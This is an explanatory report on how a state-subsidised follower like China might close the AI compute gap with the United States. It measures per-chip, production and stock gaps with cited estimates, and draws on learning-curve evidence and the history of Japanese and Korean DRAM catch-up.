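# How fast a state-subsidised rival can close a frontier compute gap

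## What is a compute gap, and how is it measured?

A compute gap is the ratio between the processing power, or compute, that one country can use for artificial intelligence (AI) and the compute that a rival can use. In 2026 the United States leads China. The biggest designers of AI chips in the two countries are Nvidia and Huawei, respectively. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and together with several allies it also restricts the machines and parts that China would need to make equally good ones. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes how the Chinese government heavily subsidises its chip industry and urges Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Forecasts of how quickly a country in China's position can catch up differ by years depending on which gap is meant.

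The length of the lead matters for AI safety because a leader that is years ahead can spend some of that time on testing and safeguards and still come first, while one that is only months ahead has little time to spare for them.

### Why AI developers need compute

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, because it means adjusting the model's internal numbers over and over using data. Running the finished model, called inference, takes a smaller calculation for each piece of text it produces. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions that a chip can do at the same time, so developers buy specialised chips and wire thousands of them together. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips, and GPT-4, released in 2023, on a reported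 25,000 newer chips.

Better chips are only part of that growth. IAPS cites an estimate that about 40% of the increase in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from using faster ones and 33% from running them for longer. A developer with weak chips can therefore partly compensate by using more of them for longer, but this is expensive. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies with a breakdown available, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

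### What an AI chip consists of

An AI chip sold as one unit contains several pieces of silicon in a single package. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside it, holds data and feeds it quickly to the logic die. Both rest on an interposer, a base whose dense wiring connects them. Packaging is the manufacturing step that joins these parts. It matters because a single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so a designer who wants more logic area has to place several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

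A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Engineers name nodes in nanometres. Newer nodes have smaller numbers and fit more transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) into the same area. The process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, by Epoch AI's figures. The best process in mass production at SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, fits 113 million. The most advanced nodes depend on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines, and export controls keep them out of China.

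Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. Manufacturers print many dies on each wafer, a disc of silicon, and a stray defect can ruin the die it lands on. If defects fall evenly, yield drops exponentially as dies get bigger:

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI works through a case in which 70% of phone chips of 137 square millimetres come out working. At the same defect density, only 12% of dies of 800 square millimetres would. That makes sense of a choice Huawei made for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, which has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each where its predecessor had two of about 665. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the shrink would double the yield, from about 18% to 35%. A factory can process only so many wafers a month, and each wafer also holds about 1.7 times as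 many of the smaller dies. The same wafers would therefore give about 3.3 times as many working dies or, since each die is smaller, about twice the area of working silicon.

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is nearly useless, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022 and was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. "8-bit" is the precision with which the chip stores each number, and lower precision allows more speed. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's chip with the faster memory, reaches about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100e. Nvidia's B300 counts as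 about 2.5.

### One chip, one year's production, or the whole stock

People quote very different numbers for the gap between the two countries, and often they are measuring different things.

The per-chip gap is the ratio of performance between the best chips on each side. Nvidia's B300 has a theoretical peak of 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and the Ascend 950 has 2 quadrillion, a gap of nearly 7×. At 8-bit precision, the gap is about 5×.

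The production gap compares a year's output. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100e and Huawei 880,000, a gap of roughly 25×, because Huawei makes both fewer and weaker chips. Much of the memory in Huawei's chips comes from foreign stockpiles and smuggling or is of a slower type. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI estimates the gap would be nearly 200×. Both figures cover only Nvidia and Huawei, and including the other companies in each country would probably widen the ratio slightly. Nvidia accounted for about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, while Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese-designed chips.

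The third gap, in the total stock of chips each side has accumulated, is much smaller. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a gap of about 7×. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates China's stock at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about a seventh of a world total of about 20 million. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from roughly a million H100e that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Without these, ChinaTalk's figure falls to about 9% of the total, close to *The Epoch Brief*'s. An estimate of the stock is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts chips by location or by user.

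The stock gap is much narrower than the production gap because China's stock includes imported, smuggled and rented compute, none of which counts as Huawei's production. By the same estimate, only about 900,000 of the 2.8 million H100e came from Chinese designers. Chinese buyers legally imported about 460,000 and smuggled in about 450,000, and the rest is rented.

A wide production gap becomes a wide stock gap within a few years, unless imports or rentals make up the difference, because so much of the stock is new. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts 2025 sales at more than 10 million H100e out of about 20 million ever sold, so around half of the world's stock was less than a year old at the end of that year. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) assume that a chip starts work four months after it is sold. The site they studied, one of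 China's largest AI data centres, was running almost entirely on Huawei's 2025 flagship chip in November 2026.

### From a ratio to a lag

The lag indicates how long catching up might take. It is the number of years since the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. A ratio such as "25 times less" is awkward for forecasting because it does not indicate how long catching up might take.

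Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor g every year. Then T years ago the leader had its present compute divided by g^T. Set that equal to the follower's present compute, and g^T has to equal the gap. Taking logarithms gives

lag = ln(gap) / ln(g)

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from about 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, a factof about 4.3 in two years, or 2.1 a year. At that rate, a 25× production gap is a lag of ln(25) / ln(2.1), or about 4.3 years, and the 200× gap on Chinese HBM alone is a lag of about 7 years. Each doubling of the gap adds only about eleven months, so the lag can be estimated fairly well even from poor data. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales have a 90% range that spans a factor of about two, and an error of that size changes the lag by less than a year.

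The other two gaps need their own growth rates. According to Epoch AI, the speed of a single AI chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. The world's installed stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and that rate can serve as an estimate of growth in the American stock.

| What is compared | Gap | Leader's yearly growth | Lag |
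|---|---|---|---|
| One chip (B300 and Ascend 950, 4-bit) | 6.75× | 1.6× | 4.1 years |
| Production in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | 25× | 2.1× (forecast) | 4.3 years |
| The same, with Chinese-made HBM only | 200× | 2.1× (forecast) | 7.1 years |
| Installed stock, United States and China | 7× | 3.3× | 1.6 years |

The gap per chip and the gap in stock are nearly the same ratio, but the per-chip gap is a lag of four years and the stock gap is a lag of less than two, because the stock has been growing much faster than chip speed.

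The result for a single chip agrees with that of a cruder method, comparing release dates. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia chip from 2022, and on that basis Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is three to four years behind.

The result for production agrees less well. The factor of 2.1 is a forecast, whereas a lag strictly looks backwards, and growth has been faster in the past. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate a 25× gap is a lag of 3.5 years. Shipment estimates imply an even shorter lag. IAPS estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, three times as many as in 2023, so Nvidia must have passed Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100e at around the end of 2023, a little under three years earlier. The 4.3 years are how long Huawei would need to reach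 Nvidia's 2026 output if Huawei's output grew from now on at the pace Epoch AI expects of Nvidia. That number is more useful for forecasting catch-up, although Nvidia's own output will also grow in the meantime.

The formula can also be written as gap = g^lag, which shows how the ratio can grow while the lag stays the same. If the leader's chips get 1.6 times faster every year, a follower four years behind faces a gap of about 6.6×. At 2.05 times a year, the same lag produces a gap of about 17.7×. Epoch AI expects the gap per chip to jump from roughly 7× to 17.5× in 2027, when Nvidia moves to its next generations, but still expects Huawei to be three to four years behind. Headlines about the ratio would make Huawei look further behind, though the change would come from Nvidia speeding up. If the leader slows down instead, the ratio can shrink even though the follower is improving no faster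 than before.

### What H100e leaves out

Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy but argues that operations per second is the most useful single number about a chip built to perform operations. That seems fair, but the number comes from a specification sheet and can overstate or understate the chip's performance in practice.

The clearest omission from H100e is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic die. One moves 1.6 terabytes a second and the other 4, yet they count the same in H100e. The difference matters most in inference, where the chip repeatedly reads the model's numbers from memory. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China under the export rules, counts as only 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for serving models to users. China legally bought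 about 1.5 million H20s, so its chip stock is probably more useful for inference than the H100e total implies. On Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's 2026 output is nearly 200× smaller than Nvidia's in arithmetic but 71× smaller in bandwidth.

An H100e total also doesn't account for how the chips are networked. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip does no work while it waits for data. In Nvidia's current systems, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in its group of 72, but only 100 gigabytes a second to chips outside it. Huawei partly compensates for its weaker chips by linking them in much larger groups, currently of 384.

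Software largely determines utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and it went back to Nvidia. Ascend chips still count at their full peak speed in every H100e total.

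These omissions affect growth rates as well as levels. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Better bandwidth would make Huawei look stronger than its H100e count indicates, while poor software makes it weaker. Epoch AI judges that Huawei's chips currently deliver less in practice than the count suggests, which would make the true production gap somewhat wider than 25×.

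## How much does production experience cut the cost of chips?

A producer that has made 25 times fewer chips than its rival usually pays more for each one, because manufacturers get better at making a chip by making it. Economists summarise the effect in a learning curve:

cost = a × Q^(−b)

Q is cumulative output, the number of units the producer has made so far. The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). With a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. A chip that costs $100 to make after the first million units costs $80 after two million, $64 after four million and about $51 after eight million. The savings slow down because each further 20% cut takes twice as much extra output as the one before.

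If the leader and the follower both double their cumulative output every year, the ratio between their costs stays the same. To narrow the cost gap, a follower that learns only from its own production must increase its cumulative output by a larger percentage than the leader does.

### Why yield improves with practice

In chipmaking, most of the learning shows up as higher yield. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, write the cost of a working chip in a form equivalent to

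cost per working chip = cost of a wafer / (chips per wafer × yield)

A factory pays about the same to process a wafer however many of its chips work, so a 20% drop in yield raises the cost of each working chip by 25%.

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of a factory's output can be faulty when it starts on a new chip, and that this share can fall below 10% with experience. If the cost of a wafer stays the same, raising the yield from 10% to 90% makes each working chip nine times cheaper. At a learning rate of 20% per doubling of cumulative output, a ninefold fall in cost takes almost ten doublings, or about 900 times the initial output. Raising the yield from 90% to 100% would then cut the cost by only another tenth, so the cost has to fall more slowly unless the factory finds savings elsewhere.

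Yield rises slowly because a chip goes through hundreds of operations, many of which depend more on know-how than on science. Some chips fail because a particle lands on them, and others because a step drifts outside its tolerances. Engineers have to trace each kind of fault back through the production line before they can fix it. *The impact of market demand and innovation on market structure* (Siebert and Zulehner, 2009) describes how makers of memory chips also repair chips that have only a few defective cells, mostly by blowing fuses with a laser. This helps to raise yields from under 1% to over 50% during a memory chip's commercial life.

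### Memory chips, 1974 to 1992

For years the standard learning rate for chips was 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced this figure to a 1974 article in *Business Week* and a Commerce Department study of average prices from 1964 to 1975, which did not control for other factors. To get a better estimate, they used quarterly data on shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers. The data are old but still relevant to AI chips, because the memory dies in HBM are DRAM.

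Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs and inferred them from prices. DRAM chips of one generation are nearly interchangeable and sell at one price. If each company chooses how much to produce given what its rivals produce, its profit margin depends on its market share, s, and on how strongly buyers respond to price. Their baseline assumption was that a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 1.8%, which gives

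cost = price × (1 − s / 1.8)

A company with 18% of the market would then have a cost equal to 90% of the price. This cost is what the company currently spends to make one more chip, minus the future savings it expects from the experience. Because of those savings, it can make sense to sell a new chip for less than it currently costs to make.

Next they had to decide whose production counts as experience. A spillover is a cost reduction that one producer gets from another producer's experience, and they allowed for two kinds:

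experience = own output + α × output of others in the same country + γ × output in other countries

All outputs are cumulative. A weight of 0 would mean that a company learns nothing from the chips that others make, and a weight of 1 would mean that it learns as much from them as from its own.

The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 14% to 29% across generations. The weights averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ. A company therefore learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one that a rival made, and spillovers were as strong across borders as within them. Total spillovers were large because the rest of the industry had typically made more than three times as many chips as any one company.

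Irwin and Klenow found no general difference in learning speed between Japanese companies and others. In seven of the eight product lines they tested, the two groups' learning rates were statistically indistinguishable. In the eighth, the rate was 17.7% for Japanese companies and 16.7% for the others. Many American observers at the time believed that Japanese companies had won the DRAM market by learning faster. One earlier study estimated that Japanese and American producers both started a generation in 1978 with yields of about 2%, and that by 1982 the Japanese had reached 39% and the Americans 26%.

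Experience with one generation of chips did little to cut the cost of making the next. Irwin and Klenow could test seven cases, and the carry-over was large enough to matter in two. When the 64K generation arrived, seven companies with no record in DRAM entered the market and five established ones left. Irwin and Klenow concluded that, with product cycles of three to five years, any gains from promoting a chip industry may be short-lived. A leader's experience also loses much of its value when a new generation begins, which helps a follower, but only if the follower can make the new generation.

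The 20% average learning rate is more reliable than the rates for single generations. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, to separate learning from general technical progress, the average fell only to 18%. But the rate for the 1-megabit generation fell from 18% to 1%, and the rate for the 4-megabit generation rose from 19% to 32%. Cumulative output and time both increase steadily, so their effects are hard to separate with a few years of data on one product. The spillover weights are less certain than the average learning rate. They drop to about 0.2 if demand responds less strongly to price than Irwin and Klenow assumed, and rise to nearly 0.4 if it responds more strongly.

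Later work on DRAM has mostly arrived at similar numbers. Siebert and Zulehner studied twelve generations up to 2004 and found learning effects comparable to earlier estimates and similar across generations. *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (Siebert, 2010) estimated a learning rate of about 20% after allowing for the sales a company's new chips take from its own older ones. Such a company holds back some output to protect the older product, and an economist who overlooks this will underestimate the learning rate. But *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects over the Life Cycle* (Siebert, 2002) found smaller learning effects after allowing for several products, so the direction of this correction is unclear.

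### Foundries, 2004 to 2019

The logic dies in AI chips come from foundries, factories where companies such as TSMC and SMIC make chips to other companies' designs. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates a learning curve for foundries from 17,089 survey responses in which chip designers reported the prices and quantities of their wafer orders between 2004 and 2019. The sample covers about a fifth of the wafers that such designers buy worldwide, and the analysis excludes memory chips. The responses identify each foundry's country but not its company, so the paper treats each country as a single producer.

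The model allows a foundry to learn from three sources: its own output on a given technology (roughly, a process node), its own output on other technologies, and other countries' output on the same technology. The estimated learning rate depends heavily on how many of these sources are included.

| What counts as experience | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own output on the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
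| Also own output on other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output on the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

In the full version, a wafer that the foundry made on another technology counts as 0.18 of a wafer on the technology in question, and a wafer made abroad counts as 0.14.

The prices of 90-nanometre wafers show why spillovers raise the estimate so much. Taiwan and Japan entered first, at high prices that fell quickly. China entered later, at a much lower price that fell slowly. If foundries learned only from their own output, that slow decline would suggest China learned almost nothing by producing. China's low starting price makes sense if foundries also learn from each other, because much of the learning had already happened elsewhere.

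That reading is plausible, but government subsidies in the first years of production would create the same pattern, and Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out for China. Other follower countries also entered at lower prices than the leaders, which supports that reading. However, Goldberg and colleagues define cross-border learning to include improvements in the machines that foundries everywhere buy. Some of what they call a spillover may therefore be better equipment, which a follower can use only if its suppliers are free to sell to it.

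Both studies put the learning rate near 20%, but they differ on how widely the learning spreads. Irwin and Klenow found that a DRAM company learned about as much from making one chip as from rivals making three. Goldberg and colleagues found that a country's foundries learned about as much from one domestic wafer as from seven foreign ones. These ratios are not quite comparable, since the first compares companies and the second compares countries.

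The studies also disagree about how much experience carries over between technologies. Goldberg and colleagues found substantial carry-over, perhaps partly because they counted a foundry's output on all its other technologies, while Irwin and Klenow counted only the previous generation of DRAM. Evidence from elsewhere in the industry tends to support some carry-over. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found it to be pervasive in EPROMs, a type of erasable memory chip, and suggested that it could explain why Intel led that market for several generations. Gruber also found some sign that Japanese companies learned faster, contrary to Irwin and Klenow's result for DRAM. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that companies with experience of the immediately preceding process were more likely to adopt the next one, but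 found no evidence that older experience helped. A leader that has worked through every node in order probably starts the next one with an advantage, which fades if it skips a generation.

A leader can also charge less now to gain production experience that lowers its later costs. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that Taiwanese foundries typically would have charged 9% more if they had ignored those future savings. Keeping prices down reduced their profit margin by about 8.6 percentage points. A follower without subsidies has to match those prices while its own costs are still high.

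### Learning takes engineers as well as volume

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that learning came from deliberate work to raise yields, although the formula makes it look like an automatic result of keeping a factory running. Appleyard and colleagues report that factories improved faster when managers assigned more engineers to experiments and problem-solving. A state can guarantee orders for a chipmaker, but those orders will bring costs down slowly if there are too few skilled people to find the faults.

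Those people are also hard to spread across projects. Hatch and Mowery found that a new process draws engineers away from existing ones, which disrupts learning on them. A company also loses some knowledge when it moves a process from its development site to a production factory, though it loses less if the two sites are close together and use identical equipment. So a follower that has to replace foreign machines with domestic ones will probably lose some of what it has learned, even if the new machines are equally good.

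Poor early yields can keep a chipmaker's costs above its competitors' for years. Appleyard and colleagues compared eight production processes for 4-megabit DRAM, assuming each wafer cost $1,000. Before yield losses, a chip cost about $15. One early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more per working chip than the best performer, so its costs were nearly double. The gaps narrowed over time but had not closed after three years.

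In their wider sample, factories that began with many defects struggled to catch up, especially on the most advanced processes. Appleyard and colleagues expected this, because know-how takes time to spread between companies through job moves and technical journals. The result suggests that spillovers are weakest at the frontier, where a follower in AI chips needs them most.

### What a 25-fold gap in experience costs

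Suppose that the leader has made 25 units of some chip for every one the follower has made, that the learning rate is 20%, and that the two sides are otherwise identical. If neither learns from the other, the ratio of their costs is

25^0.32 ≈ 2.8

so the follower pays 2.8 times as much per chip.

Now let each side learn from the other, with a rival's chip worth one-third of one's own, as in Irwin and Klenow's results. The follower's experience is 1 + 25/3, or about 9.3. The leader's is 25 + 1/3, or about 25.3. The gap in experience shrinks from 25× to 2.7×, and the cost ratio becomes

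2.7^0.32 ≈ 1.4

The number 25 comes from the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 and is only illustrative. That gap is measured in H100e for a single year, so it partly reflects faster chip designs, whereas manufacturing experience accumulates with each wafer made over a product's life. TSMC and SMIC also gain experience from making phone chips and other products. The table also includes the 200× gap that would apply if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, and results calculated with the weights that Goldberg and colleagues estimated for foundries.

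| Learning rate | Weight of a rival's output | Cost ratio at a 25× gap | Cost ratio at a 200× gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (DRAM) | None | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 20% (DRAM) | One-third | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 22% (foundries) | None | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| 22% (foundries) | One-seventh | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With spillovers, the size of the gap hardly matters. However little the follower has made, it has at least a third of the leader's experience (or a seventh, if spillovers are weaker), which limits its cost disadvantage. Without spillovers, the disadvantage keeps growing with the gap. Whether there are spillovers also matters more than the learning rate. At a 28% learning rate, the old industry figure, a follower with one-third spillovers and a 25× gap would have costs 1.6 times the leader's, no higher than at a 10% rate without spillovers.

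A follower keeps what it has already learned when spillovers are cut off, so the effect on an existing product builds up gradually. If spillovers stop for the follower with spillovers of one-third and a cost ratio of 1.4, and both sides then double their cumulative output, the leader's cost falls by about 20%. The follower's cost falls by only about 3%, because most of its experience came from the leader and its total rises only from 9.3 to 10.3. The cost ratio widens from 1.4 to 1.7. On a new product that begins after the cut-off, the follower has no borrowed experience and faces the full cost ratio of 2.8.

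For the follower to sell at the leader's cost, a government would have to cover about 27% of the follower's costs if there are spillovers and about 65% if there are none. Past support appears to have been much smaller. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that from 2004 to 2019 Chinese foundries' production costs were about 6% lower than Taiwan's after accounting for the other factors in their model, and they interpret this difference as subsidy. Their estimates for Japan and South Korea are nearly the same. The 6% excludes research subsidies and any production support that was offset by other cost disadvantages.

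Export controls would put the cost ratio for a 25× gap between China and the frontier somewhere between the rows with and without spillovers, but the evidence does not show where. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that knowledge spreads through shared customers, equipment suppliers such as ASML, licensing, foreign investment and the hiring of engineers, but they could not measure these channels separately. They stress that companies can choose to withhold knowledge from particular countries. Controls on machines and chip orders block some of the channels but leave others open, such as hiring.

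### What the curve leaves out

A learning curve begins with the first unit of a product that the company already knows how to make. Irwin and Klenow treated research before production as a fixed advantage or disadvantage for each company, separate from the learning curve. Goldberg and colleagues did not model entry into a technology. Both studies estimated costs from producers that had already brought a chip to market, so neither can be used to estimate how likely a newcomer is to do so.

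Siebert and Zulehner found similar learning effects in every generation of DRAM, yet the number of producers rose from 15 in the 4K generation to 30 in the 4-megabit one, then fell to 8 in the 1-gigabit one by 2004. They attribute the fall to the rising cost of developing each new generation, which eventually outpaced the growth in demand. A typical plant cost about $500 million in 1985 and about $5 billion in 2007. The companies that dropped out may have learned as fast as the others, but they could not afford to start producing the next generation.

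In the 4-megabit processes that Appleyard and colleagues studied, entering the market late also cost more than entering with poor yields, because prices fell so fast after the first producers entered. A reserved home market can protect a follower from that loss by keeping prices there high, but it does not give the follower a process it lacks. If SMIC doubles its cumulative output on its best process, its chips should get cheaper, but they will still have only about half the transistor density of Nvidia's newest chips.

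## How long did Japan, Korea and Taiwan take to catch up in chips?

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each began by borrowing foreign chip technology and came to lead part of the industry. Japan caught up with the United States in DRAM in 1979, about eight years after making its first DRAM chip. Samsung, the most successful Korean company, also took about eight years to catch up in DRAM, from 1983 to 1991. Taiwan's TSMC took about three decades to gain the lead in logic chips.

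Catch-up is easiest to date in DRAM because each generation holds four times as many bits as the one before, from 1K (about a thousand bits) to 4K, 16K, 64K and so on, up to 1M (about a million) and beyond. Chuma and Hashimoto (2008), in *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization*, list when each generation first went on sale, so a follower's lag can be measured from that date to its own first sale. A new generation arrived about every three years and sold for five or six, according to *Jump to becoming* by ETRI, South Korea's state electronics research institute. A chipmaker two years late could still find buyers, but one four years late had little time left to earn back its investment.

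### Japan chases a moving target

Japanese companies had been following American ones since the 1950s, with mixed results. According to Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), Japan was a net exporter of semiconductors from 1956 to 1968, largely because it specialised in transistors for radios. Most of these transistors used germanium. As the industry moved to silicon, Japan's transistor imports grew by 45% a year and overtook its exports in 1968.

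Much the same happened in DRAM. Intel launched a 1K chip in 1970 and Japan's NEC had one a year later. But Japanese companies then fell well behind in designing 4K and 16K chips, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Manufacturers in Japan enter the DRAM market and integration densities are improved*. Texas Instruments had found a way to store each bit with one transistor instead of three, which made the chip much smaller. Another American company, Mostek, had cut the number of pins on the package from 22 to 16.

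Japan's lag was short when measured by dates, but it persisted. Okuyama, the president of a Japanese chip company, writes that Japan had finished developing its 4K chips by about 1974, a year after Texas Instruments. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, recounts that American companies moved on to 4K just as Japan was catching up at 1K, and on to 16K when Japan had nearly mastered 4K.

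A follower can work as fast as the leader and still stay behind indefinitely. Suppose each generation takes three years to develop and the follower starts work on a chip when the leader begins selling it. The follower finishes three years later, just as the leader launches the next generation, so it remains three years behind.

In 1974 word reached Japan that IBM planned to use 1-megabit memory chips in its next computers by about 1980. IBM spent about 300 billion yen on research that year and Fujitsu, Japan's largest computer maker, spent 25 billion, according to *超LSI国家プロジェクト* ("The VLSI National Project"). Okuyama estimates that at its normal pace Japan would not have developed a 1-megabit chip until 1988.

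The government and five electronics companies responded with the VLSI Project, which ran from 1976 to 1980. VLSI stands for "very-large-scale integration", meaning chips with more than 100,000 components. *The Fab visualizations*, a web book, puts the budget at about 72 billion yen, with roughly 30 billion from the state. CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* gives the government's share as $300 million. That is about the whole budget at the exchange rates of the time, so the figure probably includes the companies' money.

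Japanese companies also began to develop two generations in parallel, starting on 64K chips at the same time as the Americans while still working on 16K. In the example above, a follower that does this launches the newer chip alongside the leader but has to pay for two development programmes at once. Hitachi completed its 64K chip in May 1979, according to a manager's memoir published by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, and Chuma and Hashimoto list Hitachi as the first company to sell one, in 1980. Toshiba was selling a 1M chip by 1986, two years before Okuyama's date for developing one.

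Shin stresses that the Japanese companies did not skip a generation, and that cheap, reliable 16K chips did most to win them the market. In 1980 the American computer maker Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers, and found that chips from the best American supplier had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one. Japanese companies had concentrated their research on manufacturing. They had also invested a larger share of their sales, with capital spending averaging 17.8% from 1973 to 1978, compared with 12% for American chipmakers. Most of the Japanese companies were divisions of large electronics groups, which could pay for new factories out of other profits when chip sales fell. Japan then held more than 70% of the DRAM market until about 1990.

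Historians disagree about how much the VLSI Project contributed. Only 15% to 20% of its budget went to joint laboratories, and Shin thinks the project mattered mainly because it turned the companies' attention to manufacturing and future generations of chips. *半導体の歴史* ("A History of Semiconductors") gives more credit to two other laboratories, which groups of the companies ran alongside the joint one. These worked on practical 64K and 256K chips, while the joint laboratory studied basic techniques for 1M. The companies continued this work without subsidies from 1980 to 1986, so they evidently thought it was worth paying for.

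### Samsung goes from four years behind to first place

Until 1983 South Korea mostly assembled chips for foreign companies. Only 4.3% of its semiconductor production that year involved processing wafers (Kim, 1996, *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry*). In February 1983 Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided to invest heavily in memory chips. The company already had some experience from a small chip factory it bought in 1977. It had developed a 64K chip by November 1983 and was exporting it by the autumn of 1984, four years after Hitachi began selling its own. Asia Business Daily's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle* reports that Korean builders cut the time needed to build a chip factory from the usual two or three years to six months.

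| DRAM generation | First on sale | Korean lag |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | Hitachi, 1980 | 4 years |
| 256K | Fujitsu, 1983 | About 2 years |
| 1M | Toshiba, 1986 | 1 to 2 years |
| 4M | Hitachi, 1989 | 6 months to 1 year |
| 16M | Hitachi, 1991 | None |
| 64M | NEC and Samsung, 1994 | None |
| 256M | Samsung, 1997 | Korea ahead |

The lags from 256K to 4M are less certain than the others. A blog post, *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009), puts Samsung two years behind at 256K, one year at 1M and six months at 4M. *Institutions and knowledge* (Kenney, 1998) puts Korea two years behind Japan at 1M and one year at 4M, but it dates the 1M chip from a joint project of three Korean companies that finished after Samsung had a working chip. In both accounts the lag halves with each generation. ETRI's *In commemoration of the 70th anniversary of Korean independence from Japan* (2015)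 claims that Korea was slightly ahead by 4M, but ETRI helped coordinate Korean chip research and has an interest in an early date. At 16M, Shin credits Samsung rather than Hitachi with the first mass production, also in 1991.

These dates show how much faster than the leader a follower has to move. To close a lag of L years in T years, it must cover L + T years of the leader's progress in T years, so its speed relative to the leader's has to be

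(L + T) / T

Samsung closed a four-year lag between 1984 and 1991. It made eleven years of progress in seven, so it advanced about 1.6 times as fast as the leaders. If Japan was a full three-year generation behind in 1976, it advanced twice as fast as the leaders for three years, which is the rate that developing two generations at once would achieve. If it was only one year behind, it needed to advance about 1.3 times as fast over the same three years.

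Samsung copied the Japanese strategy by developing 4M and 16M chips almost together. It also took two technical gambles. The first was to switch early from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers, which only IBM had done. Equipment for the larger wafers normally cost 1.4 times as much but was 1.8 times as productive. Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much because it bought the equipment at a discount during a recession, so its investment per chip fell by a third.

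The other gamble was on the shape of the chip. By the late 1980s memory cells no longer fitted side by side on a flat surface, so chipmakers had to either dig trenches into the silicon or stack cells on top of it. The industry was evenly divided. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest DRAM makers, chose trenches, but their yields fell and they had to switch methods halfway. Samsung chose stacking and became the largest DRAM producer in 1992. Korea as a whole did not overtake Japan in memory chips until 1999, so the date of catch-up depends on whether one compares companies or countries.

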